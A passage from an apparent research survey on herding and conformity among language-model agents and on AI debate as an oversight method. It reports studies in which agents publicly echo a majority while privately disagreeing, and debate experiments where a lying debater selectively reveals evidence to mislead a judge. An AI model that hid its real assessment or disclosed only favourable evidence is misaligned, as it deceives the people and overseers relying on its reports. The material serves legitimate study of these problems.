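Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model, came close to the human figure, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B reached more than eight times that figure.

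The researchers also checked whether the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted what later agents would recommend. The table compares this correlation with the one between the independent world's choices and popularity. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| | Weak: independent choices | Weak: first 30 | Strong: independent choices | Strong: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
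| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Later agents' choices could correlate highly with those of the first 30 even without copying, because instances of one model may choose the same songs independently. The models' independent choices were in fact more concentrated than people's. The gap between the two correlations is stronger evidence of copying, because later Gemma 3 4B agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, although that ranking correlated little with what the model recommended when it saw no counts.

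More capable models diverged less. The rank correlation between divergence and a composite benchmark score was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Capability and reasoning mostly go together in this sample, so their effects are hard to separate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, diverged less under strong influence than Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a higher score but answered without extended reasoning. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with the same score as DeepSeek-R1, did not diverge less than Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning also didn't lead DeepSeek-R1 to ignore the counts, since it referred to popularity in every reasoning log.

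Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half to see whether the worlds corrected themselves. Among people, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among models, the change varied in direction and averaged about zero under strong influence. A longer run might still have produced a correction.

The comparisons between models, and between worlds with and without counts, are controlled, but the comparison with people is not. People listened to songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they wanted, while agents read exactly four sets of lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results only as a qualitative benchmark. Another of their measures is less alarming, because counts increased the inequality of success less in reasoning models' worlds than in people's.

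### Trading on a private signal

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave three language models a trading game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and everyone can see the earlier trades and the current price. Before each turn, every trader states what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, so the experimenters can tell directly who would ignore the signal.

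The price makes this game different from the urn game. If the first two traders buy, the odds that the asset is worth 100 rise to 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and the price rises to about 84. A third trader with a bad signal expects the asset to be worth 70. That trader would follow the first two in the urn game but should sell here, because the price already includes what the first two knew. If the price adjusts fully, traders never gain by following others against their own signals.

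In a second version, the market maker, who sets the price, doubts that the traders know anything, so the price adjusts slowly. Traders can then profit by following others.

| Share of decisions | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good signal, sell on bad | 45.7% | 61.1% | 50.9% | 94.9% |
| Trade on one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 36.3% | 20.1% | 5.1% |
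| Same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 0% |
| No trade whatever the signal | 12.3% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee report cascades in 0 to 5% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% of people's. In the few cases where models made the same trade whatever the signal, they traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

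The models' explanations suggest a less flattering reason, which is that the agents left the earlier trades out of their reasoning rather than weighing that evidence and rejecting it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents sometimes bought on a bad signal at a price of about 16, because that signal left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100. But four of the six earlier traders had sold. Those trades reduced the chance to about 7%, so buying was a mistake.

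A third version, in which the price stays at 50, confirms this. The fixed price makes the game work like the urn game, so traders should follow the majority once it leads by two. The models still acted on their own signals in 99.7% of decisions. After two purchases, a trader who sells on a bad signal gets 50 for an asset with an expected value of 70. Hansen and Lee classify these decisions as rational in their table because they use that word for buying on a good signal and selling on a bad one, but they acknowledge that the models missed chances to profit by herding.

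This comparison with people is much better controlled than the one in the song experiment, because the models played by the same rules with closely matching instructions. But the human results come from a small group in an earlier study. The people had practice rounds, and the models received a written record of their earlier decisions and reasons. The models also differed widely from one another, which the average does not show. With full price adjustment, Llama 3 70B followed its signal both ways in 99% of decisions and Amazon's Nova Pro in 37%.

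Small changes in wording could affect the models' choices more than the size of the payoff did. Varying the payoff from nothing to a million pounds per unit of game currency had little effect, but when the experimenters made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time. A later version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* reports that models do herd when herding is optimal, provided the prompt explicitly guides them to seek profit.

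Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, also found that prompts changed how much models herded. The four models they tested herded somewhat less than the 65 to 75% they cite for people in cascade experiments. A profile describing an investor who values collective wisdom raised the rate to 90%, so a low rate in one experiment is not a fixed property of a model.

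Models that trade calmly in one experiment may not do so in another. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually traded near an asset's fundamental value in a type of market where people produce bubbles. But in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), 14 newer models showed human biases, including a strong tendency to expect recent price movements to continue. Traders with this expectation can all buy together without ignoring any private signal, so neither study directly tests for cascades.

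### Weighing advisers and passing on beliefs

Other experiments remove the price and tell the model how reliable each source is. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. Each clue or adviser was right 66.7% of the time in a medical case, 55% in a legal case and 70% in an investment case. When the evidence favored one answer by the equivalent of a single signal, the models chose it 85 to 94% of the time, and when the margin was larger, they almost always did.

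The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the correct weight. The models gave advisers a weight of about 1.55 in the legal case, 0.66 in the medical case and 0.71 in the investment case. They gave their own clues 0.81, 0.57 and 0.85, respectively. The researchers conclude that high uncertainty makes models rely too much on the majority, in a way that resembles human social pressure.

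Converting the weights back into reliabilities makes the effect look smaller:

| Case | Actual reliability | Own clue, as weighted | Adviser, as weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% |

The models treated advisers as roughly 60% reliable in every case, so they may have given too little attention to the stated figure. Uncertainty also changed with the subject, so something about legal cases could explain part of the difference. Still, when their own clue and the advisers exactly balanced, the models sided with the clue only 40% of the time in the legal case, compared with 61% in the investment case. They gave human and AI advisers the same weight.

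The experimenters supplied the advisers' decisions in that study, so no model's mistake could influence the next model. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) built chains in which earlier agents' decisions influence later ones. In one example, each agent reads different posts by the same social media user and decides whether the user spreads hate speech. A language model turns the text into a simple signal, which is right 80% of the time. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule, the odds calculation from the urn game, to combine the signal with earlier agents' decisions.

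They prove that such a chain will eventually herd, and one of the two runs they show settled on the wrong answer. Letting agents see a limited number of recent signals delays the herding but doesn't prevent it. These results are weak evidence of how language models respond to a crowd, because the program makes the decision rather than the language model.

Passing on more information can avoid the problem. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had networks of 12 and 23 agents identify a film from private clues such as "crime". In each of 15 rounds, every agent received a new clue and told its neighbors how likely it considered each of three films. Both networks settled on the correct film, *Pulp Fiction*. This fits the theory that cascades depend on agents sharing only coarse answers, but the agents also kept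 receiving new clues, and the study had no comparison group that exchanged only verdicts.

### Why songs and signals give different results

Differences between the models are unlikely to be the main explanation. The three trading models came out in 2024 and were not reasoning models, so they resembled the models that followed the song counts most and should have herded heavily if model type were decisive. GPT-4o took part in both the song and adviser experiments. It was among the most reliable at choosing the better-supported answer from stated odds, yet under strong influence its song choices diverged further than those of four of the five reasoning models.

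List position also explains little of the models' tendency to follow the counts. Under weak influence, each agent saw the songs in random order, and every model still followed the counts. Without counts, most models chose titles fairly evenly from the whole list, while people strongly favored the top. Position may therefore have inflated the human figure under strong influence more than the models' figures.

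The information available to the agents is a more plausible cause. A trader knows that its signal is right 70% of the time and can calculate an expected value from that alone. The trading models did so and neglected the other information. A song agent first has to pick from 48 titles without reading any lyrics, so it has little evidence of its own, and the most obvious additional information is a popularity count of unknown reliability. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. The heavier reliance on advisers in the legal case, where every source was weak, is also consistent with this explanation.

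The song task also has no right answer, and an agent asked what to recommend to others can reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what others like. If its choices differ from those made independently, that is a sign of herding but not necessarily of error. Hashemi and colleagues use the word "cascade", but nobody can tell whether an information cascade occurred without knowing the agents' private signals.

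Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, tested both situations with one task. Ten managers, played by GPT-4o agents or people, repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and saw whether each hire succeeded. Some saw only their own results, and others saw everyone's. When one group really was best, sharing results raised total successes by 4.75% among GPT-4o agents and 17% among people. When all the groups were equally good, sharing didn't improve hiring but made it much less even. GPT-4o agents that shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group, while those working alone made 5 to 15% from each group.

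People and an ideal Bayesian algorithm also concentrated their hires, though less than GPT-4o did. All played the same game, but people played 50 rounds, while GPT-4o played 200 and had a program summarize the results for it. Gao and Bai note that no information was lost. Everyone saw the same early successes and stopped trying the alternatives. Following others can thus help a group find the best option, but it can also make the group settle on one for no good reason.

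No experiment has yet given the same models the same choices and varied only whether they know how reliable the earlier choices are. Until one does, the trading results offer only weak reassurance about a panel of AI judges that can see a running vote tally. Like the traders, these judges would be looking for a right answer, but they usually wouldn't have a reliable measure of one another's accuracy or a price that already accounts for the earlier votes.

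## When agents in a discussion keep their disagreement to themselves

The agents that recommended songs and traded assets saw only what others had chosen. Agents in a discussion can also object and give reasons, but studies have reached different conclusions about whether this makes them more accurate. The 2023 paper that introduced multi-agent discussion reported gains, but Choi and colleagues later credited most of them to the vote at the end. Both can be right, because discussion can beat a single agent without beating a simple vote. When Choi and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks, a single agent averaged 62%, five agents that discussed the questions averaged up to 70%, and five that only voted on their first answers averaged 72%.

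### Why counting opinions doesn't help on average

In Choi's mathematical model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and the agent picks an answer at random with those probabilities. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that chose that answer, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 60%. On average, three of the five will then answer correctly and two incorrectly. After one round, each agent's expected belief in the right answer is:

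(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%

A particular discussion can move beliefs in either direction, but the expected belief stays at 60% however many rounds follow, a property that makes the process a martingale. Discussion can still make the final vote less accurate by making the agents' answers more alike. A majority vote of these five agents would be right 68% of the time if they voted independently, but only 60% if discussion led them all to the same answer.

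The proof assumes that agents only count answers and that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it hears. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

Discussion can still help if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues created this advantage artificially by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, accuracy with a small Qwen model was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary discussion and 77% for voting. But this method requires knowing the right answers. When they instead let agents keep any answer that matched the majority, accuracy was 75%, still lower than with voting.

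### The critical withholding rate

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, try to explain when right answers have this advantage. Withholding means stating the majority's answer in public while giving a different one when asked in private. The model has three rates:

- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway.
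- The internalization rate, a, is how often an agent that has done this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate, g, applies to agents that state their own view. Visible disagreement makes some agents reconsider, and g is the rate at which this moves them from wrong to right, minus the rate at which it moves them from right to wrong.

Suppose almost everyone in a very large group is wrong. In each round, a fraction c of the few correct agents withhold their answer, and a fraction a of those adopt the wrong one, so the correct minority shrinks by ca. The other correct agents speak up. Some of them change their minds when they see that everyone disagrees, but they also make some of the wrong agents reconsider. The net effect is growth of (1 − c)g. The minority therefore grows if:

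(1 − c)g > ca

Solving for c gives the critical withholding rate, below which a correct minority can win over the group:

c* = g / (g + a)

With g = 0.2 and a = 0.6, the critical rate of withholding is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. In a group where a minority of 100 agents is correct, if 25 of them withhold their disagreement, 15 of those adopt the wrong answer. The 75 who speak bring a net gain of 15, so the minority stays the same size. If 40 withhold, the minority loses 24 agents and gains 12. If only 10 withhold, it loses 6 and gains 18.

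If agents never internalize what they say, the critical withholding rate is 1, so a correct minority can recover at any rate below that. If g is zero or negative, the minority can't grow even when everyone speaks openly. Choi's counting agents are in roughly this position, since right and wrong answers influence them equally.

The threshold affects only whether a group can recover from a wrong start. As long as g is positive, a group in which everyone is right stays right at any withholding rate. Above the threshold, a group can settle on either answer, depending on how many agents were right at the start.

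### Measuring the rates

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues had five agents act as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates. The shared briefing contained three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger, but the agents' private notes, once pooled, tipped the balance to the stronger. In each of three rounds, an agent posted a recommendation and could disclose one of its notes. The researchers then gave it the same information in a separate query and requested a recommendation that no other agent would see.

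Nine models were tested with an instruction to answer honestly, with an instruction to value cohesion, and with neither. Agents withheld disagreement most often when told to value cohesion and least often when told to be honest. Discussion improved less on the first vote in groups whose withholding rate was further above their critical rate.

The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on MedEInst, a set of medical cases in which one altered finding changes the diagnosis. The pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents had to combine facts from documents held by different agents. The net correction rate there was negative in every setting, so the model predicts that groups will never recover from a wrong majority, but discussion still brought a small gain.

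One reason for the mismatch is that the model tracks only whether statements are right or wrong and ignores evidence. On all the tasks, groups recovered from wrong majorities more often than the model predicts, and these recoveries happened when agents shared private facts. The task also affected how much agents withheld. They withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option, and most on MedEInst, where most private facts are neutral.

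The measured withholding rate also includes agents whose minds were changed by a newly disclosed fact, because it counts every agent that disagreed with the majority in private and then stated the majority's answer in the next round. For models that reason before answering, the disclosed evidence and the agent's new private answer both favored the majority in most of these rounds. A high rate for such a model therefore doesn't mean that its agents were usually hiding disagreement.

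### Why reasoning reduced the gain

Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off in six models, or down to its lowest setting in one case, and the gain from discussion increased in all six. The change didn't consistently affect how much agents withheld. But agents internalized the majority's answer less, or no more than before, and their net correction rate rose, which raised the critical rate.

The agents had instructions to count the findings they could see, and most started with more findings for the weaker candidate. An agent that counts carefully will favor that candidate until the agents share enough of their private notes, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning makes agents submissive.

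Reasoning models also tended to disclose notes that supported their own choice, so the decisive evidence often stayed private. GPT-4o-mini, an older model without built-in reasoning, shared more of this evidence but used it less well. A group's accuracy was roughly the rate at which it shared enough evidence multiplied by the rate at which it then answered correctly. For example, a hypothetical group that shares enough evidence 60% of the time and then answers correctly 50% of the time succeeds in 30% of cases, while one with rates of 20% and 90% succeeds in 18%.

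### Overriding what agents say in public

These results are correlations, so Mansuri and colleagues also ran an experiment with four models in which they controlled the withholding rate. In one condition, a program replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's, which set c to 1. The gain from discussion almost disappeared, but this was nearly inevitable because a group's score depends on its final public answers, which the program had overwritten.

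In the opposite condition, the program replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, which sets c to 0. This increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so the replacement could not increase their gain.

### Persuasion, conformity and second thoughts

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may have yielded to pressure, learned something from a good argument, or just answered differently on a second try. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions, and on the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

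In 37% of cases, agents changed their answer when reconsidering alone. Without this comparison, researchers would wrongly attribute many of those changes to the group's influence. Among the agents that had kept their answer when alone, 29% adopted another agent's answer after seeing only the others' choices.

| When the agent changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
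|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Not alone, but after seeing others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing their reasoning too | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Following others thus corrected slightly more errors than it caused. The effect depended heavily on whether any agent had the right answer. Almost half of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone had no correct agent to follow.

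Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing the full reasoning made 107 majority answers newly right and 107 newly wrong, so accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% either way. Hao and colleagues also gave the agents most likely to follow others an instruction to think independently. The agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

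To test when agents change their minds, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made agents answer after reading the other agents' messages but before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the agents that would go on to change their answer already gave the new one, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered without seeing messages. The gap was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, at 52% versus 35%. The reasons an agent writes after changing its answer are therefore poor evidence of what changed it.

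With the Qwen model, the agents responded to each other's reasoning as well as to the number of votes. Seeing another agent's reasoning without its stated answer multiplied an agent's odds of switching to that answer by about 3.7 on average, while seeing the answer without the reasoning multiplied them by about 1.8.

Batra and colleagues also measured how much independence the group lost. If ρ is the correlation between agents' being right or wrong on the same question, three agents are worth this many independent voters:

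3 / (1 + 2ρ)

After 12 rounds of discussion on questions where they had initially disagreed, three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model. Three agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10. After three rounds, discussion had improved on the first vote by about one percentage point in two models and by an uncertain amount in the third. But in all three models, discussion led to unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone did.

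People in groups also follow majorities, though apparently less readily than language models do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 online human discussions of a logic puzzle with discussions among language models. The models followed majorities more often, mentioned fewer of the answers that only one member had chosen at first, and settled sooner. Discussion still raised the average member's score, from 59% to 71% among people and by 2 to 12 points among the models. But when only one of three agents had started with the right answer, about half of the model groups ended with an average score below that agent's.

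### Traces of an abandoned answer

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of the answer it gave up. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to connect the building to Spain and Spain to Madrid. An agent first answered correctly by itself. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the first agent answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain, so any sign of Spain inside an agent that now says "Rome" comes from the model's own processing.

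They looked for such signs with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. They measured how often the intermediate step ranked among the top 100 word fragments and subtracted how often an unrelated name did. A score of 1 would mean that the step always ranked there and the unrelated name never did.

| Model | Gave in | Score after giving in | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score, earlier answer hidden |
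|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three models, agents that switched to the majority's answer still carried clear traces of the intermediate step behind their original answer. In the last two columns, where the agent could no longer see its first answer, the traces appeared in all four models. The model can work out the step again from the question while stating the majority's answer, so the traces don't show that an agent is holding on to its earlier opinion.

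Hiding the first answer also changed behavior a lot, particularly for Qwen3.5-4B, which then gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Similarly, when Batra and colleagues relabeled another agent's message as the reader's own, the same text had more influence on all three of their models. Whether a discussion system shows agents their earlier answers could therefore matter as much as its instructions about speaking up.

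Ni and Zou tested whether the intermediate step still affected the answer by artificially strengthening its internal signal. At the most effective setting, this restored the original answer in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated name. Strengthening the intermediate step had no clear effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the setting after seeing the results, so these figures may overstate the effect.

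Reading these internal signals has not yet produced a better way to vote. In free discussions among three copies of each model, Ni and Zou counted the answer that each agent's internal activity most favored as its vote. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, this was no more accurate than counting stated answers in any of the four models. The absence of a trace is also hard to interpret, because the trace nearly vanished in three models when a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular answer, although nobody had given them a reason to change their minds.

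### What a private answer can reveal

Asking an agent in private is much easier than reading its internal activity, but the reply is still just an output from a different prompt, and small changes in the question can alter it. On a set of difficult science questions, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. Mansuri and colleagues found that asking for the public and private answers in a single reply made agents seem to internalize less and hide more.

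An agent's public answers can show more agreement with the group than its private answers do, or less. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with private objections went along with the group in public 64% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. But the experimenters had assigned those objections, so the agents may have been playing a part. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in factual discussions where a few participants kept repeating a false claim. The other agents gave the false answer in private after 52% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 20%.

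Those private answers probably weren't just summaries of the discussion. When Huang and colleagues asked the agents specifically for their own view, 86% of the false answers remained. This doesn't establish that a model has beliefs in the way a person does. But a private answer shows what an agent would say in that context if the others couldn't hear it, and that is enough for a designer to tell whether the public discussion misrepresents the votes the agents would cast alone.

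In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents read ambiguous comments from other agents, guessed what the group privately thought, and sometimes abandoned correct judgments to match that guess. Showing them the private judgments everyone had recorded often corrected the group's decision, without telling them the right answer. This can work when many of the initial judgments are right, but in a hidden profile most are wrong.

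## Whether opposed debaters bring out the evidence a judge lacks

Debaters have a reason to mention evidence that cooperative groups often leave out, because a debater wins by telling the judge whatever weakens the other side's case.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of passports, because each debater had a reason to bring up what the other had left out. The exchange ends when one debater has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

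Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument, each picking the best reply available, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between two strong players is evidence about the opening move, although the players never try most possible continuations. A debate can therefore be short even if the full set of arguments is enormous.

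That approach suits questions that depend on one point. It fits less well with a task like the student election, where many small facts must be added up and refuting one does little to decide the answer. For such questions, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They expect people to find these debates hard to judge.

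### A debate in six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from a few inked pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Two debaters then saw the whole image, which the judge could not see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing inked pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The liar could not fake a pixel but could choose misleading ones, and won if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The honest debater still won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, averaged over who moved first.

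Part of that improvement came from making the liar commit to one digit. In a harder version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Both are still higher than the judge's accuracy with random pixels, even though the liar chose half the pixels.

The successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest debater had no way to show one.

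The experiment tests the logic of the game rather than its effect on people. The debaters planned their moves by testing thousands of continuations on the judge itself, and they could not use words to flatter or confuse it.

### When the judge doesn't know what to ask

Economists had studied the same situation decades earlier, with lawyers and salespeople in mind. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can rely on information from people who want a particular decision. In their model, these people can hide evidence but can't fake it, much like the debaters with their pixels.

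Take the faulty patch again, and suppose that four independent facts bear on it:

| Fact | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The patch processed a month of old payments without error | 3 to 1 for "safe" |
| An outside programmer found nothing wrong with the code | 2 to 1 for "safe" |
| The patch failed a test on refunds | 4 to 1 for "faulty" |
| The company had to withdraw the same programmer's last patch | 3 to 1 for "faulty" |

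Starting from even odds, the four facts together give:

3/1 × 2/1 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

The patch is twice as likely to be faulty as safe, so a judge who knew all the facts would reject it. A single adviser who wants the patch released will mention only the first two facts. A judge who takes these at face value puts the odds at 6 to 1 that the patch is safe and approves it.

A more suspicious judge could ask about refunds and treat silence as a bad sign. One biased adviser may then be enough, as Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed. But the judge has to know that refund tests exist, that the adviser has seen the results, and which decision the adviser wants. A person supervising an AI system that knows far more than they do will often not know these things.

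An opponent who wants the patch rejected and also knows all four facts would mention the refunds and the earlier patch. Even the trusting judge would then arrive at odds of 1 to 2 and reject the patch. More generally, if the facts revealed so far would lead the judge to the wrong decision, a debater who prefers the decision the judge would make with full information gains by revealing the rest. When there is such a debater, a wrong decision can survive only if that debater plays badly. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

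The argument guarantees the right decision but not the right degree of confidence. If the debater for release sees that the case is lost and stays silent, the judge rejects the patch at odds of 12 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The verdict is the same, but the difference matters if someone later uses the judge's confidence to decide how much more testing the patch needs.

A judge may also start with a prejudice. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modeled a jury that is biased in advance and mistakes the evidence each side has selected for a random sample. The jury still reaches the full-information decision, provided both sides choose to produce evidence. This result comes from an idealized model of a civil trial with statistical evidence.

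### Facts that competition leaves hidden

In the four-fact example, the judge decides correctly because each fact helps a debater who knows it and can prove it. The judge can decide wrongly if a fact helps neither debater, or if the debater it helps doesn't know it or can't prove it.

Suppose the patch fails only on refunds, and the company can switch off automatic refunds and process them by hand. The best decision is then to release the patch with automatic refunds off. But one debater gains only if the judge approves the patch as it stands, and the other only if the judge rejects it, so neither has any reason to mention this option. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, call Milgrom and Roberts's conditions on the parties' preferences restrictive.

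The original debate proposal, by Irving and colleagues, partly addresses this problem by letting debaters choose their own answers, which may even be the same. A debater who knows about the switch could open with the third option and win. Debaters can't do this if the experimenter assigns one to argue for "release" and the other for "reject".

If neither debater knows the decisive fact, no reward for speaking will bring it up, although a reward might make one of them look for it. The fact might be that some customers pay in dinars, whose third decimal place the patch rounds away. Gentzkow and Kamenica studied parties who can investigate without spending money or effort, and found that more competition never makes the possible outcomes less informative overall. This is because any party can add to what the others reveal, but none can remove any of it.

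Investigation usually takes money or effort, though, and this can reverse the result. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* analyzes experts who invest in finding evidence and can then hide it. One expert's investigation can displace another's, even if they want opposite decisions, and the decision maker may prefer to consult only one of them. For questions that neither debater can answer, Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Without the second condition, debaters could escape every hard question by pleading ignorance.

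Evidence that nobody can check is the biggest problem for debate. Suppose the debater for release claims that a customer's engineer tested the patch and praised it over the phone, and the opponent says the call never happened. The judge can't tell who is right. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, where debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals it.

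*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) compares three cases in which two fully informed parties want opposite decisions. If the parties cannot lie, the decision maker learns the truth. If they can lie without consequence, the decision maker learns nothing. If the consequences for the liar grow as a claim departs further from the truth, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates in its own favor, and the decision maker sometimes chooses wrongly. An AI debate is probably closest to this last case, because a large lie is easier to expose than a small one.

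The judge doesn't have to be able to check everything, however. According to *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995), a decision maker who knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences can draw full and correct inferences with surprisingly little proof. A game that Irving and colleagues played informally shows how this can happen. Two people see a photograph and argue about whether it shows a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes the point. One provable pixel therefore backs up many claims, as long as the opponent knows whether each one is true.

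### Same model, different documents

In judged debate, two copies of one model that receive the same documents and instructions have no hidden profile between them, because neither holds a fact that the other lacks. The judge may know less than both, and debate is supposed to close that gap. Identical debaters may still overlook the same fact, and exchanging information won't correct that.

Opposed interests may not bring out the evidence when debaters have different tools or documents, because the debater who wants it to come out may not recognize it. Suppose the debater for release has read the code and knows that the patch rounds to two decimal places, while the debater for rejection has the customer list and knows about the dinars. The second debater wants to find a fault but has no reason to think that the currency is one. The first debater could see the problem if anyone mentioned dinars,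 but would gain nothing by pointing it out.

Even a fact that is damaging by itself stays hidden if only the debater it hurts knows it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, point out that most earlier work on competing parties assumed they had the same information. In their model, each party may or may not have evidence, and their evidence differs. If revealing and hiding evidence are both free, adding an opponent contributes new evidence but doesn't change what the first party reveals.

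Suppose each debater independently has an 80% chance of knowing each of the four facts about the patch. At least one debater knows a given fact 96% of the time, but the judge hears that fact only if the debater who benefits from it knows it, which happens 80% of the time. The judge therefore hears all four facts in 41% of debates. If both debaters revealed everything they knew, as in the HiddenBench runs with forced disclosure, the judge would hear all four in 85% of debates.

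A judge can partly infer hidden evidence from a debater's silence. Suppose the debater arguing for release has a test result in half of all cases, and half of those results are bad. The debater reveals every good result and hides every bad one. When the debater mentions no result, there is a one in three chance that they are hiding a bad one. If the judge knew that the debater always had a result, silence would prove that it was bad.

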